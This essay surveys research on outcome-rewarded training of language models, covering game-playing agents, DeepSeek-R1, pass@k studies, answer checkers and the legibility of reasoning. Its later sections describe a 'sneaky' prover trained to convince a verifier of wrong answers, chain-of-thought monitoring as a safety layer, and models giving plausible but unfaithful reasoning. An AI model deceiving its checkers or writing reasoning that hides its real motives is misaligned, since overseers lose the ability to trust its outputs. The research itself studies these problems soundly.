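Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Programs that train with copies of themselves can develop private codes, in which a hint about red cards might mean "discard your oldest card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested such programs in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The programs scored about 24 out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only about 2.5 with partners from separate training runs that used the same method. In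 a small trial with human partners, one of these programs averaged 9.15.

Hu and colleagues then kept programs from relying on arbitrary codes by shuffling features such as card colors differently for each partner during training. An agreement that "red means discard" no longer worked. This version averaged 15.75 with human partners. It hadn't learned from human games, so it did better because it avoided arbitrary conventions, not because it copied human ones.

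Diplomacy offers a more direct test of whether human habits help. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and they need one another's cooperation to get far. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA without human data to play versions of the game without messages between players. In a two-player version, it reached superhuman strength. In the full game, when one DORA played against six copies of a program that had learned from human games, it averaged about 11% of the points, less than the one-seventh share (14.3%) expected of an equal player. A lone copy of the other program did even worse among six DORAs, so DORA wasn't simply weak; the two programs had learned incompatible ways of playing.

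In a 2022 follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues kept self-play but added a penalty for moving away from a model of human play. The objective has the same form as the one for chatbots, with expected game score in place of a rater's approval. They entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games, and a rating system ranked them first and third.

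Cicero, a program from Meta, also negotiated in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero, too, planned its moves with a penalty for straying from human play.

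Conformity helped in these games because the score depended on how other people responded. A hint in Hanabi is useful only if the partner understands it, and an offer of support in Diplomacy works only if the other player recognizes and trusts it. A private code that wins when the program plays with copies of itself is therefore a bad strategy with people, rather than a good one that they unfairly reject. The problem showed up in the game score once the partners were human, without any rater having to disapprove of the codes.

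## Does outcome reward lead language models to unusual correct solutions?

In most experiments so far, outcome-rewarded training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has mainly made language models more reliable at solutions they could already produce. If the lesson of AlphaGo Zero carries over, though, RLVR should lead them to unusual methods that work.

### Learning without worked solutions

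The best-known attempt is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They argue that imitating human reasoning limits a model to what its examples contain and keeps it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". So they skipped the usual training on worked solutions and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

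At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded correct final answers, or code that passed its tests, and gave a second reward of equal weight for separating the reasoning from the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for these tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such rewards in long training runs. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak ($\beta = 0.001$). Every 400 steps, they replaced the reference model with the current model, so over 10,400 steps the model could move far from its starting point.

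On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's single-answer accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also reasoned at much greater length and began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

These are large gains in correct answers, but higher scores don't show whether the methods would have surprised a mathematician. Checking one's work and trying another approach are familiar human habits. The base model was also trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say this exposure let it produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. R1-Zero's reasoning did have an unusual style, which was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

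DeepSeek's next model, R1, is a rough test of whether human examples limit a model. DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, then put it through several more stages of training.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Chinese high school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
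| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 71.5% |

R1 did slightly better on two tests and worse on the other two. If human reasoning patterns were a serious restriction, it should have done worse on all four. The models also differed in other ways (for example, R1's reward favored reasoning in a single language), so the human examples may not explain either result.

### What the base model could already do

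A model can raise its score by learning to solve new problems or by more reliably solving those it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these by giving base models and their outcome-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds, in mathematics, code and problems with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts per problem (pass@128).

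A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1%, while the trained model solves A in 90% and never solves B. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

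A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the result there. The pattern was the same for code, where guessing is also hard because a program has to pass every test.

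Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were to the base model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers resembled the most predictable of the base model's own answers. They were therefore less unconventional than the base model's, if unconventional means improbable before training. But two problems are very few, and this measure, like the typicality estimates, averages over tokens, so it could miss an unusual method.

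Imitation did more than outcome reward to expand what a model could solve. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that examples mainly restrict a model. Examples from a stronger model can contain methods the student would almost never have tried.

The contrast with Go may come from how the programs explore. AlphaGo Zero's search sometimes tried moves that its network rated poorly, while the language models in Yue and colleagues' experiments learned only from complete answers that they happened to generate. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration might change their result and leave open whether much longer training would.

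### New abilities that an average can hide

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling average doesn't rule out new abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tracked the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost a larger number that it had previously been able to solve. (Some apparent gains may be luck. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256.)

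They blame the losses on continued training on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem. If one in eight attempts succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 256 is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

More training on that problem can't noticeably improve pass@256, but it can still make the model favor its usual solutions even more. On two harder sets of problems, increasing training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised accuracy on a single attempt only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

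When Chen and colleagues instead trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The training had no correct answers to reinforce on these problems, so it could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which made other answers more likely. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%. That is only three more problems out of 30, and on the three other tests the result was within half a percentage point of the base model's.

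*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on problems a model can already solve could help it solve harder ones. The chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 7,500 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. The whole solution was improbable before training, but every step in it may be ordinary, so a model can learn to solve a new problem without finding an unusual method.

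Other recent papers also describe much of the improvement as a change in which answers a model gives. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which studied arithmetic, found that training changed the model's outputs but didn't reshape how it represents reasoning errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method for protecting problems that the base model could sometimes solve, and found that most of the method's advantage came from preserving the model's ability to solve them. That evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

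### Rare proofs that training neglected

Formal proofs allow a stricter test, because a computer checks every step and a lucky guess gets no reward. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) took a model that could already write some proofs in Lean, a formal proof language, and trained it on 9,600 theorems. An earlier project had proved nearly all of these theorems using an enormous search.

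They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero. For each theorem, the model wrote 32 proofs, and each proof received a reward $r_i$ of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. GRPO then calculated an advantage for each proof:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{32})}$$

Training makes proofs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 32 proofs are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. The advantage depends on how many proofs are correct, not on whether a correct proof is common or rare.

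On 200 theorems kept out of training, the trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with hundreds. To find out why, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model. Training had often made the most probable correct proofs more likely, but had almost never done so for the least probable ones. They call this *rank bias*.

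Rare proofs matter most when a model has many attempts. Suppose training makes every correct proof of a theorem 20% more likely. If the model already proved the theorem in half its attempts, its accuracy on one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, while pass@512, the chance that at least one of 512 attempts succeeds, stays near 100%. If it proved the theorem in one of every 512 attempts on average, its accuracy on one attempt barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

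He and colleagues therefore changed the reward so that rare correct proofs earned slightly more:

$$r_i = R(x,y_i)\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}(y_i)}{G}\right)$$

Here $R(x,y_i)$ indicates whether Lean accepts proof $y_i$ of theorem $x$, $G$ is the number of proofs in the group, and the rank is lowest for the most probable proof. If correct, the most probable proof receives a reward of about 0.75 and the least probable receives almost 1. An incorrect proof still receives 0.

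They also tried making several updates from each batch of proofs. GRPO stops raising a proof's probability once it has risen by a set proportion within a batch. Common proofs tend to reach this limit first, so later updates have more effect on the rare ones.

| Training | Theorems proved, out of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Three updates per batch | 8,006 |
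| Extra reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| Extra reward for rare proofs and two updates per batch | 8,065 |

The model had 32 attempts at each theorem and saw each theorem only once, so it couldn't have improved by practicing the same theorem. The model trained with standard GRPO proved 153 more theorems than the untrained model, while the best variant proved 358 more. The four modified versions also used a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. He and colleagues tested this penalty alone and found that it prevented the decline at large numbers of attempts but improved little on the original model. With the extra reward, the model did slightly worse when it had only one or two attempts.

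These proofs were verified, so the evidence concerns correct answers, not just variety of style. But a proof counted as "rare" if the model was unlikely to generate its full text, which may be only because of its commands or length. The experiment therefore shows that outcome-rewarded training can neglect improbable correct answers, but not how many of those answers used unusual methods.

### Why an exact verifier didn't prevent this

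Lean accepted the rare proofs and gave them the same reward as the common ones, so the neglect of rare proofs must have come from how training used those rewards. He et al. note that GRPO's objective doesn't itself favor probable proofs, and they suspect the cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns the objective into changes to the model.

A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model gives answer $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$, and training adjusts the numbers $\theta_i$ in whatever direction increases the average reward fastest. One small step then changes each number by

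$$\Delta\theta_i = \eta\, p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\bar r$ is the average reward. The change is proportional to $p_i$, partly because the model writes common answers more often and so gets more feedback on them.

Suppose the model gives a common correct proof 30% of the time and a rare correct proof 1% of the time. The rest of its attempts are wrong, and each wrong attempt is different. The average reward is 0.31, so the common proof's number rises by $0.207\eta$ and the rare proof's by $0.007\eta$. Because probabilities must add up to one, an answer becomes more likely only if its number rises by more than the average, here $0.062\eta$. The rare proof's number rises by less than that, so the proof becomes less likely even though the verifier accepts it every time.

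A real language model is far more complicated, since a change that helps one proof can also help similar ones. Still, the example shows that a rare correct answer can lose out to other correct answers even when an exact verifier never wrongly rejects it. As with the forty ants, the harm comes later, when the model is given a theorem that only the neglected approach can prove.

### Rewarding rare strategies

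Probability is a poor guide to whether two solutions use different methods, so Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, grouped solutions by strategy instead. For the equation $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, two solutions that use the quadratic formula belong together however differently they set out the algebra, while one that factors the equation belongs in another group. During training, the model made eight attempts at each problem, and a larger language model sorted them into groups. Hu and colleagues then multiplied each attempt's GRPO advantage by

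$$w = \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where $f$ is the number of attempts in the same group and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose five attempts correctly use the quadratic formula, one correctly factors the equation, and two fail using other strategies. Standard GRPO gives every correct attempt an advantage of 0.58. With $\alpha = 1$, the factoring solution keeps that value, while each quadratic formula solution gets 0.12.

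The larger model acts as a kind of rater here, but it only groups solutions by strategy, and a separate check decides which are correct. If it wrongly puts a correct but unusual solution in a large group, the solution gets a smaller advantage, but still a positive one. Because the weight also multiplies penalties, a failed attempt at a rare strategy is penalized more than a failed attempt at a common one, which could discourage promising approaches that are hard to carry out.

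Hu and colleagues compared models by averaging pass@N over every number of attempts up to a limit. On AIME problems with a limit of 64, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.1% before training, 11.6% after ordinary outcome-rewarded training and 16.0% with the new weights. Gains were smaller in other subjects. On medical cases with the same limit, the three scores were 55.5%, 56.0% and 56.4%. On a difficult set of mathematics questions with a limit of 256, the new method only matched the untrained model.

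They also compared solution methods, which few of these studies do. For 20 AIME problems, they collected human-written solutions, grouped them into distinct methods, and counted how many of those methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The newly trained model covered more methods than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the untrained model covered two of the five human methods and the newly trained model covered all five.

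This is direct evidence of more varied correct methods, but it comes from only a few problems. Hu and colleagues compared their model with the untrained model, not with one given ordinary outcome-rewarded training, so the gain may not be due to the new weights. Their measure also counts only methods that people had already written down, so it would not count the equivalent of move 37.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

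Lean accepts any valid proof, but most outcome-rewarded training in mathematics uses a simpler program that compares the model's final answer with an answer key. These programs reject many correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to recheck about 226,000 answers that one popular checker had marked wrong. Both models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so the share of all correct answers that the checker rejects would be lower.

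*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three rule-based checkers recognized only 35%, 47% and 58% of the correct answers in a dataset with varied answer types. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model judge on 500 competition problems. The checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. So replacing the checker with a more flexible judge doesn't necessarily reduce false rejections and can add many false acceptances.

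Checkers often reject correct answers for trivial reasons. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and found that four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. For two of the four, most rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Another checker made the opposite error, accepting 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, because it allowed small relative errors. Models don't write all of these forms equally often, so the acceptance rates don't predict how many correct answers a checker would reject in training.

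False rejections slow learning. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker falsely rejected about 20% of the model's answers. Early in one run, it found no correct answer to 50% of the problems, whereas language models judging the answers found none for 35%. GRPO provides no signal about which answers are better when every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the model learned nothing from some of the hardest problems it had solved.

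These errors also make it harder to tell what training adds. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the rule about where the final answer had to appear, the base model's scores rose on every test. Some of the apparent improvement from outcome-rewarded training therefore probably comes from the model learning to present answers in the expected form.

A checker given only the final answer can't evaluate the method, so these rejections mostly concern style. But the method can affect the form of the answer. One of the 52 rejected answers gave the probability of finding treasure on exactly four of seven islands as 0.028672. The answer key had 448/15625, which is the same number. Counting the possibilities naturally produces a fraction and calculating numerically produces a decimal, so a checker that accepts only fractions will in effect penalize the numerical method.

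Developers can avoid some of these errors by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check, but this limits what the model learns. Xu and colleagues note that training often excludes problems with harder-to-check answers, and they found that models trained on easily checked answers did poorly on those problems. A model can't earn reward for any solution to an excluded problem, whether conventional or unusual.

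## What accuracy is lost by keeping answers easy to check?

A program that checks only the final answer rewards a correct solution whether or not anyone can follow it. Training the model to also make its solutions easy for people to check may reduce its accuracy, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*. In the best-known measurement, on school mathematics, the loss was about half the accuracy gained by training on correct answers. A later experiment avoided nearly all of the loss by training one model to solve each problem and another to explain the solution, but nobody tested whether people could check the explanations.

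### Correct solutions that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics. They trained it further on grade-school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy rose a lot, but the solutions got longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

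The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers told them to forgive clumsy language and judge the mathematics. They judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions.

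The time limit probably explains some of this. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 180 words in 45 seconds, so a long solution is hard to judge even if every step is clear. The reported accuracy also combines false rejections with false acceptances, so it doesn't show how often contractors rejected correct solutions. A solution that solves the problem several times is unusual to read, but each attempt may use an ordinary method.

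### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, and it stands in for a person who is less capable than the model. The prover is told either to be helpful and write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or to be sneaky and write incorrect ones that it accepts.

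Each round of the game has four steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher. Its training resembles a reward model's, except that an answer key decides which solution should win each comparison.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems, some in the helpful role and some in the sneaky role, and the verifier scores them.
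3. Reinforcement learning makes the helpful prover's correct solutions and the sneaky prover's incorrect ones more convincing. The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.
4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting points, and the next verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the last one.

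Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. The helpful prover's reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the solution is correct and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if it is incorrect and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For the sneaky prover, the first two cases are swapped. The table shows what the helpful prover earns for four possible solutions.

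| | Score 0.5 above average | Score 0.5 below average |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | +0.5 | −1 |
| **Incorrect** | −0.5 | −1 |

This reward has false rejection built in. A correct solution that the verifier rates as less convincing than average gets −1, which is worse than the −0.5 for a fairly convincing incorrect one. If a model answered the ants puzzle with "ignore the collisions" while most of its other attempts used the textbook method, the shortcut could easily get −1 despite being right. Adding a sentence about why the collisions don't matter might prevent this.

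Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward without this feature. Each correct solution earned its verifier score, and each incorrect one got −2, which was below almost any verifier score. Training went less well. The researchers suspect the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding mistakes. They didn't test this version on people, and they may not have found the best settings for it.

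### What the game cost

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and OpenAI says it had made half the accuracy gain that came from training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

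Legibility may not account for all of the 20-point gap. One network served as both provers, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to write incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues also say they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. Most importantly, they think the trade-off may look worse than it is because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation.

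When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow. Training with a verifier ten times smaller than usual was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were also hard to follow. Poorly chosen settings might explain both results, and the human judgements for the large verifier come from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed.

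The game depends on an answer key, so it combines approval with outcome reward. In another version, the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, much as in RLHF. The prover could then learn to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and each round ended once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Later rounds generally took longer because the verifier had learned from earlier tricks. But the same pilot study found no significant improvement in how accurately people judged the solutions. This version therefore made the small verifier model harder to fool, but there is little evidence that it helped people check answers.

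### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions easy to check. They first trained the solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, on correct answers alone. They then kept it fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them. A sneaky translator, which was given the correct answer, produced solutions with other answers that were meant to convince the verifier. Training ran for eight rounds, again on grade-school word problems.

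| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in the earlier way | 22.3% |

The solver and translator together kept almost all of the gain in accuracy, while the earlier method kept about a quarter of it. But Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method used different models, scaled the reward differently, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped after four rounds, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one. They also say their prover did no reasoning before writing its proof, which could be another main cause of its low accuracy. The translator, by contrast, always started from a worked solution.

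The 56.9% also follows almost directly from the design. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They gave the translator that answer in its instructions and told it to finish with it, which it did 99.8% of the time on the test problems. Accuracy could therefore hardly fall, however bad the explanations were.

Any remaining loss would instead show up as correct answers whose explanations a rater rejects. Suppose the solver gets 57 problems out of 100 right, but the rater accepts the explanations for only 45 of those 57. Someone who relies on the rater loses 12 correct answers, although the measured accuracy is still 57%. Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores during training but not the share of answers that were both correct and accepted. They also didn't run a test with people.

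One of their examples gives some reason for doubt, though it is only one case. It shows that an explanation can become shorter and tidier without becoming easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver multiplies to get 126, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator lists the 42 and the 126, then gives the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator lists the same numbers and answers 126. The correct explanation now leaves out the addition needed to reach the total, and the incorrect one looks no worse.

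If a reader checks every step of a translation and all of them are valid, the reader can be sure the answer is right, regardless of how the solver found it. But the solver may have used different steps. The translator was instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depended only on whether the final answer matched.

Translation also doesn't make a wrong answer correct. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator explained those answers too. The training reward favored convincing explanations of wrong answers over unconvincing ones. With four attempts per problem, an explanation that scored above average could lose at most about 1.7 points, while one that scored below average lost 2.

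### A tax on the method or on the presentation?

A model may lose accuracy because the best method is one that raters can't check, or because it has to solve the problem in the same text that explains the solution. We can separate these losses by writing

$$A - A_{\text{own}} = \underbrace{(A - A_{\text{check}})}_{\text{tax on the method}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{check}} - A_{\text{own}})}_{\text{tax on the presentation}}$$

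Here $A$ is the accuracy of a model trained only to be correct, and $A_{\text{own}}$ is the accuracy of a model whose own working has to be checkable. $A_{\text{check}}$ is the highest accuracy possible if every answer needs some explanation that the rater can check, even if another model, the translator, writes it afterwards. A better translator can remove the presentation tax but not the method tax, which comes from answers that no explanation would justify to the rater's satisfaction.

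With three ants on the stick, no accuracy is lost. A solver can find the answer with the shortcut, and a translator can explain it by following the collisions. If the rater distrusts shortcuts, the translator will probably learn to do this, and the rater will approve the answer without learning how the solver found it. With forty ants, there are too many collisions to follow, so the translator has to explain the shortcut itself. If the explanation persuades the rater, there is still no loss of accuracy, but if the rater rejects every explanation of the shortcut, the correct answer is lost.

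Kirchner and colleagues measured $A - A_{\text{own}}$ at about 20 points, but their experiment can't show how much of that came from each tax. Kim and Lee's result suggests that most of the loss was due to presentation, provided that their translations really were checkable. This is also to be expected on grade-school word problems, which, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, are easy and have quite standardized solutions. Such problems rarely need a method that a patient adult couldn't follow. Neither experiment included problems that only an unusual method could solve, which is where the method tax matters most, so neither shows how large it would be there.

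Some conclusions may have no checkable explanation. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognizing a face, which people do easily but can't explain to others in words. If a rater insisted on an explanation for conclusions like these, much accuracy could be lost.

### Rewarding reasoning in a single language

DeepSeek made a similar trade-off because R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When training its successor, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

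$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

If English is the target language, a chain of reasoning with 900 English words out of 1,000 earns 0.9, which is added to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer is worth 1, correctness still counts for more than language, because a correct answer with reasoning half in English earns 1.5 in total, while an incorrect answer with reasoning entirely in English earns 1.

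The language reward may have more influence on problems the model can already solve. If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct and properly formatted, only the language reward differs between them. Because GRPO divides differences in reward by their standard deviation, even a small difference in the share of English words can have a large effect. Training would then push the model toward the solution with the highest share of English words, whatever its method.

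DeepSeek reports that the reward made the reasoning more readable but performance slightly worse. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores were about the same with and without the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower with it. This is direct evidence of a small loss in accuracy. The model works out its answer in this text, so restricting the language could make some problems harder to solve, but the test doesn't show whether that caused the drop.

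DeepSeek separated solving from explaining in another part of R1's training. For general questions, a reward model scored helpfulness from the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. A separate reward for harmlessness did cover the reasoning. If the helpfulness reward model gave lower scores to unfamiliar methods, it would still have penalized a summary that described one, but it would not have directly penalized R1 for trying one in its reasoning.

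### Does outcome reward make reasoning unreadable?

Some researchers have reported gibberish in models' reasoning, which is a more serious problem than mixing two languages, but the evidence that gibberish helps models reach correct answers is weak. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reported many badly illegible passages in R1's reasoning. When another researcher repeated the test on 100 science questions using a different company's copy of R1, almost all of these passages disappeared and the model answered slightly more questions correctly. A fault in how the first company ran the model is therefore a more likely cause of the gibberish than outcome-rewarded training.

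*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, from the autumn 2025 SPAR research programme, describes an attempt to produce reasoning that was useful but illegible. The researchers took small models that had learned from R1's outputs and trained them further on mathematics, with a high sampling temperature. Some models began to insert stray characters and fragments of code, yet remained accurate. In one solution, the model subtracts a $240 trade-in from the $800 price of a phone and divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week, all in plain English, with nonsense between the steps. The models seem to have learned to ignore the nonsense rather than reason with it.

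Pressure to write less didn't produce a useful private shorthand either. When the researchers gradually shortened the permitted reasoning, one model's responses fell to about 180 tokens and its accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%, but its reasoning was still generally legible. These were small models in somewhat unrealistic conditions, so a larger model might develop such a shorthand. In these experiments, though, developers could have removed the nonsense without losing the method.

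Reasoning can also be hard to check because it leaves out steps. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this by showing unfinished reasoning to weaker models. They collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission questions. For problems that the stronger models had all solved, they gave two small models the first part of the reasoning and asked them to finish. They repeated this with longer and longer parts and averaged the results:

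$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

In this formula, $\mu(x)$ is the small models' accuracy after seeing the first $x$% of the reasoning, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested. A high value means the reasoning helps a weaker reader throughout, not only at the end, where it gives the answer.

More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less helpful to weaker models, a quality measured as transfer utility, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model at 81%, ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still write reasoning that weaker models can use. The models also differed in size, training and many other ways, so we can't conclude from the correlation that outcome reward made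 the reasoning less legible.

Longer reasoning helped the small models more, but Kirchner and colleagues' contractors tended to make more mistakes on longer solutions. The contractors had 45 seconds, and the small models had no such limit. A rater in a hurry may be unable to follow a solution that would be clear with more time, so the accuracy lost by keeping answers easy to check depends on how much time the rater has as well as how much the rater knows.

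Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete chains of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, the chains flagged as wrong were more often actually wrong when they came from a model with high transfer utility. The same was true for the law school questions when the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. On those questions, the share of flagged chains that were actually wrong differed by 80 percentage points between the best and worst models, so at least four in five of the worst model's flagged chains were correct.

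These are false rejections of correct answers, and they made up a larger share of the flagged chains when the reasoning was less useful to a weak reader. That share also depends on how many incorrect chains each model contributed, so it doesn't measure only the judge's mistakes. The link disappeared for science questions once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed. Missing steps are a presentation problem, and Roytburg and colleagues didn't measure whether the methods were unusual.

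Training on ratings wouldn't necessarily correct this. On problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, scores from two general reward models and a third that marks individual steps had almost no relation to transfer utility. A developer who wants reasoning that weaker raters can follow would have to reward it explicitly.

### Readable reasoning may not be the real reasoning

Developers sometimes want to read a model's reasoning to see what it is doing, as well as to check its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring AI agents' written reasoning as one of several layers of protection. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what produces the agents' behavior. A proof can be valid even if the model found the answer another way, but an agent's plausible explanation for deleting a file is useless if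 it isn't the real reason.

Readable reasoning doesn't always pass this stricter test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave superficially coherent arguments each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, but a person who saw only one conversation might not notice.

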